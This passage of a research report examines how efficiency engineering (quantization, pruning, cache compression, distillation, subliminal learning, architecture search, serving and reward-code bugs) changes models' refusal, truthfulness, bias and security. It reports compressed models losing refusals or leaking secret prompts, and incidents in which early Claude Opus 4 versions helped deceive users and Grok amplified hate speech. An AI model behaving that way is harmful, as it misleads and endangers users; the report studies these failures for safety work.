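| 4 bits | 0.1 | 0.7, −0.4, 0.1, −0.5 | −0.1 |

At 4 bits, the model complies instead of refusing. Rounding would not change the decision on a request that involved only the first and third weights, because its total would only move from 0.84 to 0.8. Rounding mostly affects decisions that were already close. In a real model, many rounding errors cancel, and the popular methods GPTQ and AWQ also use sample text to choose a rounding that changes the model's outputs as little as possible.

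*Pruning* sets some of a model's weights to zero. *Distillation* trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing, usually larger model (the teacher).

### Early evidence

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of an image classifier at each of several levels of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 image classes rose or fell significantly relative to the average change. Removing 90% lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and affected 637 classes. The losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers affected 119 classes, but chance alone would flag about 50 at the 5% significance level they used.

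The pruned and unpruned networks tended to disagree about rare or difficult images. Where they disagreed, an unpruned network classified only 39.8% of the images correctly. People who looked at a sample of these images judged that 44% required fine distinctions, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also found that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the disagreement was about images without a clear right answer.

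In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three language models with 13 billion weights, Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, ethics and stereotypes. Quantizing the models to 8 bits kept nearly every score within 3 points of the original. Pruning half the weights lowered some scores by 30 to 40 points, but it also lowered general knowledge by 13 to 26 points, which an engineer would notice. Quantization to 3 bits was harder to judge because, according to the paper's project page, models compressed with the quantization method AWQ still did well on the knowledge test while their trustworthiness got worse in several respects.

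### Refusal, truthfulness and bias in newer models

Large recent models change little when their weights are stored at 8 bits, and often at 4. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, 4-bit storage lowered accuracy on capability tests by 0.6 points for a model with 375 billion weights and by 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. Those tests don't cover refusal or bias. Ferrara asked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma in 63.4%. At every lower precision down to 4 bits per weight, both models stayed within 5 points of their full-precision rates.

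At 2.8 bits and below, the rates fell by 25 to 54 points. The most compressed versions of Qwen often just repeated the opening, which any user would notice. A 2.2-bit Gemma and a 1-bit model derived from Qwen kept writing, and they endorsed the stereotype 17 and 20 points more often than the originals. A second AI judge put Gemma's increase at only 5 points. Scores on standard tests of refusal and multiple-choice bias changed by just 3 to 8 points for these two models, and those tests did not measure the lost rebuttals.

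The advertised bit width can be misleading. Ferrara found that versions labeled "3-bit" stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight because they kept some parts of the network at higher precision. The software selects those parts by how much rounding them hurts capability, a method that isn't designed to preserve a model's responses to stereotypes.

The format can matter as much as the number of bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format. With GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, versions labeled 4 to 8 bits changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. But in 7 of the 11 models reduced to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The worst case was a Llama model with 1 billion weights, and none of the models had more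 than about 7 billion. The GGUF results show that 4-bit storage doesn't have to cause these losses, but an engineer can't assume that a result for one model and format applies to another.

Truthfulness follows a similar pattern. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to label simple statements as true or false, and found little change at 4 bits in most cases. At 2 bits, one version of Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 44 points on one kind of statement, while another lost at most 12 on any kind.

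An overall bias score can stay the same while many individual answers change. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared 10 models with 50 quantized versions in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. On one test, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, but the overall score did not change significantly. As in the rounding example, answers changed more often when the model was uncertain, typically 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers mostly changed less than 2% of the time. Within a single model, bias could worsen by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improve by up to 14.1% for others.

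In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) looked at questions that a model had answered five times before quantization without choosing the stereotype. At 4 bits, between 2.2% and 5.6% of these questions drew a stereotyped answer at least once in five tries, depending on the model, and at 3 bits 6% to 21% did. Some answers would change by chance on any rerun, but fewer than 1% of the questions drew a stereotyped answer at 8 bits, so chance can't explain most of the increase. At 4 bits, Mistral had the smallest rise in perplexity, 2.8%, but the most new stereotyping, so perplexity was a poor guide to this change.

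In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found the same problem with pruning and distillation. Across 17 combinations of method and model, how much performance a model kept was almost uncorrelated with how much safety it kept (rank correlation −0.04). Models that kept more performance did tend to keep more truthfulness. Pruning half of Qwen2.5-7B's weights preserved 90% of its knowledge score but only 77% of its safety score. The same method preserved 84% of Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge score and all of its safety score. A student model distilled from Qwen kept 92% of the knowledge score and 72% of the safety score, although its fairness score rose by 24%.

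### Shortening what the model remembers or writes

Some efficiency measures don't change the model's weights. As a Transformer generates text, it stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This *KV cache* grows with the length of the conversation. Cache compression saves memory by discarding the entries for tokens that seem unimportant, often because they have received low attention scores.

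KV cache compression may discard tokens from the developer's instructions. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested prompts that contained a task and an instruction to keep the prompt secret. The models still did the task well at high compression, but they began to reveal the prompt. Leakage was minimal at low compression, rose in a middle range, and fell again at very high compression, when the model had lost too much of the prompt to repeat it. Testing only the two extremes could therefore miss the range where leakage is highest.

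*AnchorKV* (2026) notes that researchers evaluate cache compression methods almost exclusively on accuracy, and proposes changing the rule for discarding tokens so that models keep refusing harmful requests. But when the strength of this change was set very high, such requests succeeded 78% of the time, more often than with ordinary cache compression.

Developers can also save computing power by training a model to reason in fewer words. According to *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), this typically makes a model worse in at least one of three respects, including safety and hallucination. One training method caused little change in any of the three, so the loss seems to depend on how developers shorten the reasoning.

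### Subliminal learning

In the usual form of distillation, a developer can read the teacher's outputs and remove anything undesirable before the student trains on them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this filtering may not be enough. In their experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says cats.

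This *subliminal learning* works best when teacher and student start from the same base model. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' explanation shows why. Let w be the shared starting weights and w + d the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·d, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and g·d is the sum of the products of matching entries. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (g·d)g. The overlap between that move and d is a multiple of

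(g·d)²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights or sideways, but not away from them. If the student starts from different weights, g·d no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument fails.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how much the shared start matters. The experiments used versions of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference.

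| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model thus makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary, contrary to the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Sharing a base model also made no consistent difference in *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. This method is in current use, for example by the developers of the language model Beam, who combined two specialized models into one with it, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

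The effect also depended on how the student was trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did observe it with full training in Pythia. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

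The evidence mostly concerns harmless preferences in small models, and the effect looks fragile. Still, the choice of a student's base model, which looks like an engineering detail, determined here whether the same kind of data had a large effect or almost none. The trait did come from the data, which could be used to defend the low-risk assumption, but a person reviewing the number lists would have found nothing to remove.

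### One model, two programs

In reinforcement learning, developers often generate the model's attempts with one program and compute the updates with another. Both programs load the same weights, but they assign different probabilities to the same token because they differ in low-level routines (kernels), numerical precision and the order of addition, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

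The order of addition matters because computers round after each step. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Such differences can compound, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If one program gives every token a 1% higher probability than the other does, their probabilities for a 1,000-token text differ by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If the 1% differences are randomly up or down, they mostly cancel, and the typical factor is about 1.4.

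Beam's training run was much closer to the second case. The median KL divergence between its two programs was 0.00022 per token. If every token had that value, the average gap on the logarithmic scale would be 0.22 over 1,000 tokens, a factor of 1.25, but 22 over 100,000 tokens, a factor of more than 3 billion. Part of the divergence arose because the generating program's weights were on average five updates old. Right after a restart, when the weights were identical, the divergence was 0.000087.

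The mismatch matters because the update formula assumes that the model in training wrote the text it is learning from. *FP8-RL* (2026) says that breaking this assumption can make training unstable or cause it to collapse, and lists several remedies:

- *Importance sampling* multiplies each token's update by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. If these are 0.30 and 0.25, the factor is 1.2. *QaRL* (2026) credits Yao and colleagues (2025) with capping this factor so that a few tokens can't dominate, and describes a variant that discards text with very large factors.
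- *Routing replay* is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which ones, so the training program reuses the generating program's choices.
- Matching kernels make both programs perform the same operations in the same order.
- A different 16-bit format can reduce the rounding error. FP16 represents typical values about eight times as finely as the more common BF16, but covers a narrower range.

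Beam's developers used routing replay and ran the most sensitive parts of both programs at 32 bits. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes the usual explanation, rounding, and treats the mismatch as an optimization failure that grows during training. It stabilized its runs by lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly became longer. The two explanations are compatible if rounding starts the problem and large updates amplify it. A mismatch's effect on stability is much clearer than any effect on traits such as honesty.

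Rounding can also make a deployed model answer the same prompt differently at different times, even if it always picks the most likely token. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how they are rounded. A rounding error changes the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied, but everything the model writes afterward can then differ. Someone investigating a harmful answer may therefore be unable to reproduce it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab identified the effect of batch size as a primary cause of this inconsistency in 2025, and that custom kernels unaffected by batch size made repeated outputs identical to the last bit. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that higher precision also helps.

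### Which changes preserve the original model?

Some efficiency measures provably leave the model's probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. Reusing a complete KV cache is a simple example, because it only avoids repeating a calculation.

*Speculative decoding* leaves a model's output probabilities unchanged, though this is not obvious. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. Suppose the small model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the large model gives each 0.5. The program accepts a drafted A with probability 0.5/0.8 and always accepts a drafted B. It therefore outputs A 50% of the time and a drafted B 20% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, it rejects a drafted A and outputs B instead, which brings B's total to 50%. The same rule works for any two sets of probabilities, so a poor draft model affects only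 the speed.

| Efficiency measure | Result compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Faster kernel with the same operations, order and precision | Identical to the last bit |
| Complete KV cache, speculative decoding | Same probabilities, apart from rounding |
| Quantization, pruning, cache compression, distillation | A different function |

Mathematics gives little assurance about the measures in the last row. Each weight's rounding error has a known limit, but after dozens of layers the limit on the error in the final output is too loose to be useful. Engineers therefore have to test the compressed model, and their tests cover only some of the inputs it will receive. Even equivalence apart from rounding isn't always enough, since the two programs in reinforcement learning are meant to compute the same function and can still differ in ways that matter.

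## What happened when architecture search and tuning were automated before language models?

In automated machine learning (AutoML), a program proposes changes, tests them and keeps whatever scores best, whereas in compression an engineer picks the method and can at least test the result. Researchers used AutoML long before language models could write code, and some later checked how the searches had affected properties the score didn't measure.

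### Searching for settings

The simplest automated method, grid search, tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) showed in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that trying random combinations produces equally good or better networks in a small fraction of the computing time, probably because most hyperparameters hardly matter. If a network has two hyperparameters and only the learning rate affects the result, a grid of nine runs tests three learning rates three times each, while nine random runs test nine different ones.

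Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* describes two early methods, which rank untried settings by *expected improvement*. This is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 90%. Setting A will almost certainly give 90.5%, so its expected improvement is about 0.5 points. Setting B is equally likely to give 86% or 93%, so its expected improvement is 1.5 points. The program tries B next, even though its average accuracy is lower.

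### Searching for architectures

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a program to design the network itself, a method known as neural architecture search (NAS). A small network called the controller writes out a design as a list of choices. For each layer, it picks the height, width and number of the filters that scan the image, with four options for each. That gives 64 possible layers and about 10^27 possible 15-layer networks, before counting the ways to connect the layers. The program trains the proposed network, then uses its accuracy on held-out images as the reward for training the controller by reinforcement learning.

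The best of 12,800 designs had an error rate of 3.65% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable human design. The method also designed a component for language models that beat the previous best perplexity by 3.6. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* credits this work with starting the field's modern wave. The work used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 11,000 GPU-days.

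Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, reduced the cost to a few GPU-days by using gradient descent to choose the architecture. DARTS designs a *cell*, a small block of operations that the program repeats to build the full network. During the search, every connection in the cell computes a weighted average of all the candidate operations, such as different filters or no connection at all. The numbers α determine these averages, so they describe the architecture, while w stands for the network's ordinary weights. The search has two levels:

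choose α to minimize L_val(w\*(α), α)

where w\*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α)

The second line is ordinary training, which finds the weights that best fit a given architecture to the training data. The first line compares architectures, each with its own trained weights, by their loss on validation data. This data must be separate from the training data because a flexible architecture can lower its training loss just by memorizing. When the search ends, the program keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

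Finding w\*(α) exactly would mean training the network to completion after every small change to α. DARTS takes a single training step instead, and a small example from the paper shows how this kind of shortcut can change the result. Let the training loss be (w − α)² and the validation loss αw − 2α + 1. Full training gives w = α, so the validation loss becomes (α − 1)², and the best architecture is α = 1. The simplest version of DARTS treats w as fixed when α changes. Its gradient with respect to α is w − 2, and it settles at w = α = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. Looking one training step ahead, with a step size of 0.5, gives the correct α = 1. On CIFAR-10, the simplest version's designs had an error rate of 3.00%, compared with 2.76% for the version that looks ahead.

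DARTS remains influential. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) cites more than a dozen variants, including two for recognizing eye movements.

### How much does the search contribute?

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether architecture search methods were better than choosing designs at random. They drew random designs from the same set of components that the search method DARTS used, trained them briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this. On a standard language-modeling test, the best random design reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better). The published results were 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method, and 55.7 for DARTS. A second random method, in which all the designs shared one set of weights, reached 55.5, but a rerun with different random seeds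 gave 56.5. Differences this small are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

Earlier papers had compared architecture search with as few as one random design, which made search look stronger. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 random designs. Their results suggest that much of the designs' quality came from the components people had chosen, so almost any reasonable combination worked well. They also found that none of the 12 recent conference papers they checked gave enough information to reproduce its search exactly.

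Another of their results matters more for side effects. They trained four DARTS designs for 100 epochs and then for 600. The design with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600, and the design with the lowest error after 600 had ranked third after 100. A search that compares designs early in training may therefore select the ones that learn fastest instead of the ones that end up with the lowest error.

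Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, found that popular searches do have this preference. They tended to produce wide, shallow cells, in which most operations connect directly to the cell's input. When Shu and colleagues rewired these cells at random, the deeper, narrower versions trained more slowly and less stably. The original cells didn't necessarily do better on new images after training.

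### Searched designs are easier to attack

*On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) examined how secure searched designs are, which most searches had not measured. It compared designs from ten NAS methods, including random sampling, with seven human designs, such as ResNet, all trained in the same way on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the searched designs were 96.7% to 97.2% accurate and the human designs 95.1% to 96.8%. On the hardest dataset, the searched designs were 72.2% to 76.8% accurate and the human designs 62.3% to 73.9%. An engineer choosing by accuracy would usually have chosen a searched design.

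Their main test was *adversarial evasion*, in which an attacker changes a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network assigns the picture to a class the attacker has chosen. The easier attack aimed for the class the network had ranked second most likely, and the harder one for the least likely. On CIFAR-10, the easier attack succeeded against the searched designs more than 90% of the time and the harder one more than 75%. The human designs were generally more resistant. The searched designs also shared weaknesses. Of 1,000 test pictures, more than 300 could be used to attack seven of the searched designs successfully, compared with fewer than 10 for seven human designs.

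The searched designs were also more vulnerable to other attacks. When Pang and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, the searched designs lost 4 points more accuracy. It was also easier to plant a hidden trigger in them, copy their behavior by querying them, and tell whether a particular picture was in their training data.

Pang and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to early evaluation. Because full training takes a lot of computation, most searches evaluate a design long before its training is finished, so they favor designs that learn quickly. Such designs tend to have a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes little from one point to the next, and their gradients vary little between training examples. Before training, the variation between examples was more than 100 times smaller in the searched designs than in the human ones. These properties make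 training easier, but they also help an attacker, who uses gradients to decide how to change each pixel. If the gradient changes little as the pixels change, each step of the attack is more likely to work.

This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the two groups of designs differ in many ways. Shu and colleagues' results support its first half. In some tests, the randomly sampled design did not share the weaknesses of the other searched designs, which suggests that the selection, and not just the available components, caused those weaknesses.

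The proposed remedies are a more direct test. Pang and colleagues made the cells of a DARTS design deeper and replaced its skip connections, which pass data along unchanged and make training easier. The table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded.

| Design | Evasion, easier case | Evasion, harder case | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100% | 86.7% | 99.9% |
| Deeper cells | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% |
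| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% |

Both changes helped, but the network remained easy to attack. The changes also made it more vulnerable to wrong labels in the training data, perhaps because deeper cells have more trouble learning from the correct ones. Training each candidate for longer during the search can produce deeper cells, but it gives up some of the speed that made DARTS attractive. Training the finished networks on attacked pictures, a standard defense, made some searched designs about as robust as human-designed ones but worked less well on others.

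*On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that architectures designed by automated search resisted simple attacks on small datasets better than human-designed ones did, but were worse against stronger attacks. On larger datasets, they were worse against all the attacks tested.

A defender of the low-risk assumption can argue that automated engineering only has to be as safe as human engineering. In this comparison, the automated designs were less secure than the human ones, even though people had also mostly designed their networks for accuracy. But vulnerability to altered pixels is not one of a network's values, so these results don't show that automated design makes a model less honest or less willing to refuse harmful requests.

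### Searching for fairness as well as accuracy

A search can also improve such a property if the property is part of the score. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a search that scored designs on both normal and attacked images and found designs that did well on both.

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, tried this with fairness in face recognition. They first trained 29 existing architectures with different optimizers, learning rates and loss functions, for a total of 355 runs. They used two sets of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2, with equal numbers of men and women. A network made an error if the photograph it rated most similar to a given one showed a different person. To measure fairness, they counted how many photographs of other people the network ranked above one of the right person,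 averaged this count separately for men and women, and took the difference. This difference, the *rank disparity*, is zero if the network does equally well for both.

Among reasonably accurate networks, error and disparity were only weakly correlated (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so choosing the most accurate network would not reliably give a fair one. Since every network trained on the same photographs, the data alone could not explain the differences in disparity.

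They then used Bayesian optimization to search 729 cell designs together with the optimizer, learning rate and loss function, scoring each combination on both error and disparity. On CelebA, one searched model had an error rate of 3.22% and a disparity of 1.96. ArcFace, a standard system, had a disparity of 4.6, and the best of three established methods for reducing bias lowered this only to 2.7. When Dooley and colleagues applied one of those methods to another searched model, its disparity fell from 2.18 to 0.03, but its error rate rose from 3.25% to 5.20%.

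The gain on VGGFace2 was smaller. The model found by the search had an error rate of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the best existing architecture. Someone still had to decide whether the gain in fairness was worth the slightly higher error.

The searched models were also fairer across race and age on other datasets, although the search had only scored fairness between men and women. So improving one measured property can improve related ones. The models may have been fairer because they stored less information about gender. A separate classifier could identify a person's gender from the VGGFace2 model's last layer 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% for similar existing networks. The search changed the architecture and the training settings together, so these results don't show how much each contributed. Dooley and colleagues warn that their findings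 may not carry over to other datasets or definitions of fairness.

### Lion, an optimizer found by program search

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search at Google that found a new optimizer. The search started with AdamW, written as a short program, and randomly added, deleted or altered one line at a time. Each new program trained a small model for up to 20 minutes, and the search built on the programs that did best. A full search used about as much computing as one of Google's TPU chips can do in 3,000 days.

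The best of 2 million random programs was still much worse than AdamW here. Random search had worked well for Li and Talwalkar because people had filled the search space with good components, but most random programs make useless optimizers.

The researchers also had to guard against *meta-overfitting*, in which new optimizers keep improving on the small test models while getting worse on larger ones. In half of 50 searches, this began early. They therefore retested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and simplified the winner partly by hand. The resulting optimizer, Lion, updates each weight as follows:

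update = sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient) + λ × weight

new weight = weight − learning rate × update

new momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient

Momentum is a running average of past gradients, and λ is the strength of weight decay. Lion keeps only one running average, so it needs less memory than AdamW. Because Lion uses only the sign, it should share some of sign descent's tendency to spread a solution across many weights.

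Weight decay stops a weight from growing past 1/λ, where the decay term equals 1 and cancels the largest possible update from the sign term. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) describes Lion as minimizing the loss while keeping every weight within this limit. *Lions and Muons* (2025) shows that Muon with weight decay works similarly but limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix instead.

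Lion's limit on weight size matters only with some settings. For one image classifier, Chen and colleagues set λ to 10, so no weight could grow beyond 0.1. For their largest language model, with 7.5 billion weights, λ was 0.01 and the limit was 100. That run had about 100,000 updates at a learning rate of at most 0.0001, so the sign term could move a weight by at most about 10 in total, and the limit had no effect. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that weights never reach the limit if weight decay is weak enough. An engineer therefore can't tell which inductive bias Lion has introduced without knowing the settings.

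Lion also changed models in ways that the usual score did not show. The 7.5-billion-weight model had the same perplexity throughout training as one trained with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. But given one example of a task, the Lion model scored slightly higher on average, with 24.7 versus 24.1 on writing tasks and 61.7 versus 61.3 on language understanding. Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure, so this difference may mean little. The effect was clearer in an image classifier, where Lion raised accuracy by 0.8 points on ordinary photographs and 6.1 points on a much harder set. Both side effects were improvements, but the researchers did not test alignment properties such as honesty.

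### From image classifiers to language models

These cases suggest that an automated search that judges designs early in training can push many of them toward the same weakness in a property it doesn't measure. Karpathy's autoresearch loop, which trains each candidate for only five minutes, should also favor designs that learn quickly. Retesting the winners on larger models, as Chen and colleagues did, would catch designs that stop working at scale, but would miss any weakness that the larger tests don't measure either.

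Fast-learning language models may not have the same weaknesses as fast-learning image classifiers. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but must replace a whole token of text, so a smooth loss may be less useful for attacking language models. Developers also train language models for good conduct after pretraining, which they did not do with these classifiers. The fairness results are more relevant to alignment because they concern how a system treats people rather than how well it resists attacks, but they come from networks that only compare faces.

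Dooley and colleagues' solution would also be harder to apply to a language model. They could calculate rank disparity for every candidate from the same photographs they used to measure error. A newly pretrained language model has not learned to refuse harmful requests, so measuring how an architecture affects refusal would require fine-tuning every candidate and training it with reinforcement learning, which would remove much of the benefit of a quick search.

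## Which engineering changes and mistakes have altered real models' behavior?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models in controlled experiments. Developers have also published accounts of changes that altered the behavior of commercial models. Some were faults in code that only runs a finished model, and others were faults in the code that delivers rewards, data or instructions to a model. A few worked as designed but had side effects.

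### Faults in serving code

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In one, which began on August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

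On August 25, a misconfigured speed optimization began giving high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Answers to English questions sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault began with an older mismatch in numerical precision. To choose each token, the serving program draws at random from the most likely candidates. The model computed its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) set some later steps to run in 32 bits. As a result, two parts of the program could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding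 the most likely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If the fault removes the first, the program rescales the others to 0.60 and 0.40, so a token the model would have chosen 6% of the time now appears 60% of the time. Anthropic reported poor answers rather than harmful ones, but the fault would work the same way if the missing token were the first word of a refusal.

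Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that went wrong. Users began complaining in early August, and the company opened an investigation late that month. By mid-September it had reversed or fixed the faults on its own platform.

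Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, engineers released a change meant to save time and money by clearing old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

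The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers fixed it on April 10 and afterward gave the faulty change to their automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

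These four faults are fairly good evidence for part of the assumption that such work is low-risk. They made the model less useful, but Anthropic does not report that they made it less honest or more willing to help with harmful requests. The weights never changed, so replacing the code restored the model. The faults give less support to the premise that engineering results are measurable, because user complaints, rather than the company's metrics, prompted both investigations.

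### Rewards, data and instructions pass through ordinary code

The first premise of the low-risk assumption is that a model's values come from its data, rewards and written specifications. All of these reach the model through ordinary code. A function computes the reward, the training program loads the dataset, and a program puts instructions into the prompt. An engineer can therefore change any of them by accident while working on something else.

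The oldest case is also the plainest. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a language model with 774 million weights learned from human ratings to continue stories in a positive tone. During this work somebody refactored the code, which means rewriting it without intending to change what it does, and the new version flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish. If the program multiplies the whole objective by −1, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for moving away from ordinary English. But the bug flipped the penalty's sign as well, and the two flips canceled:

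intended objective = reward − β × KL

objective after the bug = −reward − β × KL

The model kept writing fluent English, but training pushed it toward the text people would like least. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text.

The formula for the KL penalty's optimum gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the original model continued a story with explicit text once in 1,000 tries, and such text earned 2 points less reward than any other text. With β = 0.2, correct training divides the odds of explicit text by exp(2/0.2), or about 22,000. The faulty version multiplies the odds by the same factor, making about 96% of continuations explicit.

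The researchers were asleep during the run and no automatic check stopped it, so they found the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI suggested letting any rater halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can halt an assembly line by pulling a cord.

A missing dataset can also do damage. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude 4 describes early versions of Claude Opus 4 that followed harmful instructions if these came in the system prompt, the top-level instructions that a developer supplies. In a simulated test, one version acted as a shopping assistant for illegal markets and looked for weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test, the early versions almost always complied with system prompts that told them to deceive an app's users, for instance by helping to sell sham medical products.

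Staff investigating the problem found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They did not think this was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to fine-tuning. The released model returned to the much lower rates of earlier Claude models. Tests caught the problem before release because someone had thought to test harmful system prompts.

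Early versions of the same model were also pretrained on data that should have been left out: about 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment about a fictional misaligned AI, without the instructions that explained the fiction. One early version sometimes acted as the fictional AI and showed loyalty to an invented chicken producer. Further training largely removed this behavior, and small experiments suggested that the transcripts had no wider effect on the model. But Anthropic could no longer rely on tests based on that experiment for Opus 4.

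A code update changed the behavior of Grok, the chatbot that the company xAI runs on the social network X, by bringing deprecated instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's account that the update was made upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025. It was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. Willison (2025) reproduces the company's explanation, which it reached by experimenting with parts of the prompt. One line encouraged Grok not to fear offending people who are "politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to be engaging. According to xAI, these lines together led the bot to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

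xAI removed the old code and began publishing the prompt. Its account does not mention any test that the update should have failed. Two of the three lines look harmless on their own, so a reviewer who read them one at a time might well have let them through.

### Errors in the reward code at Anthropic

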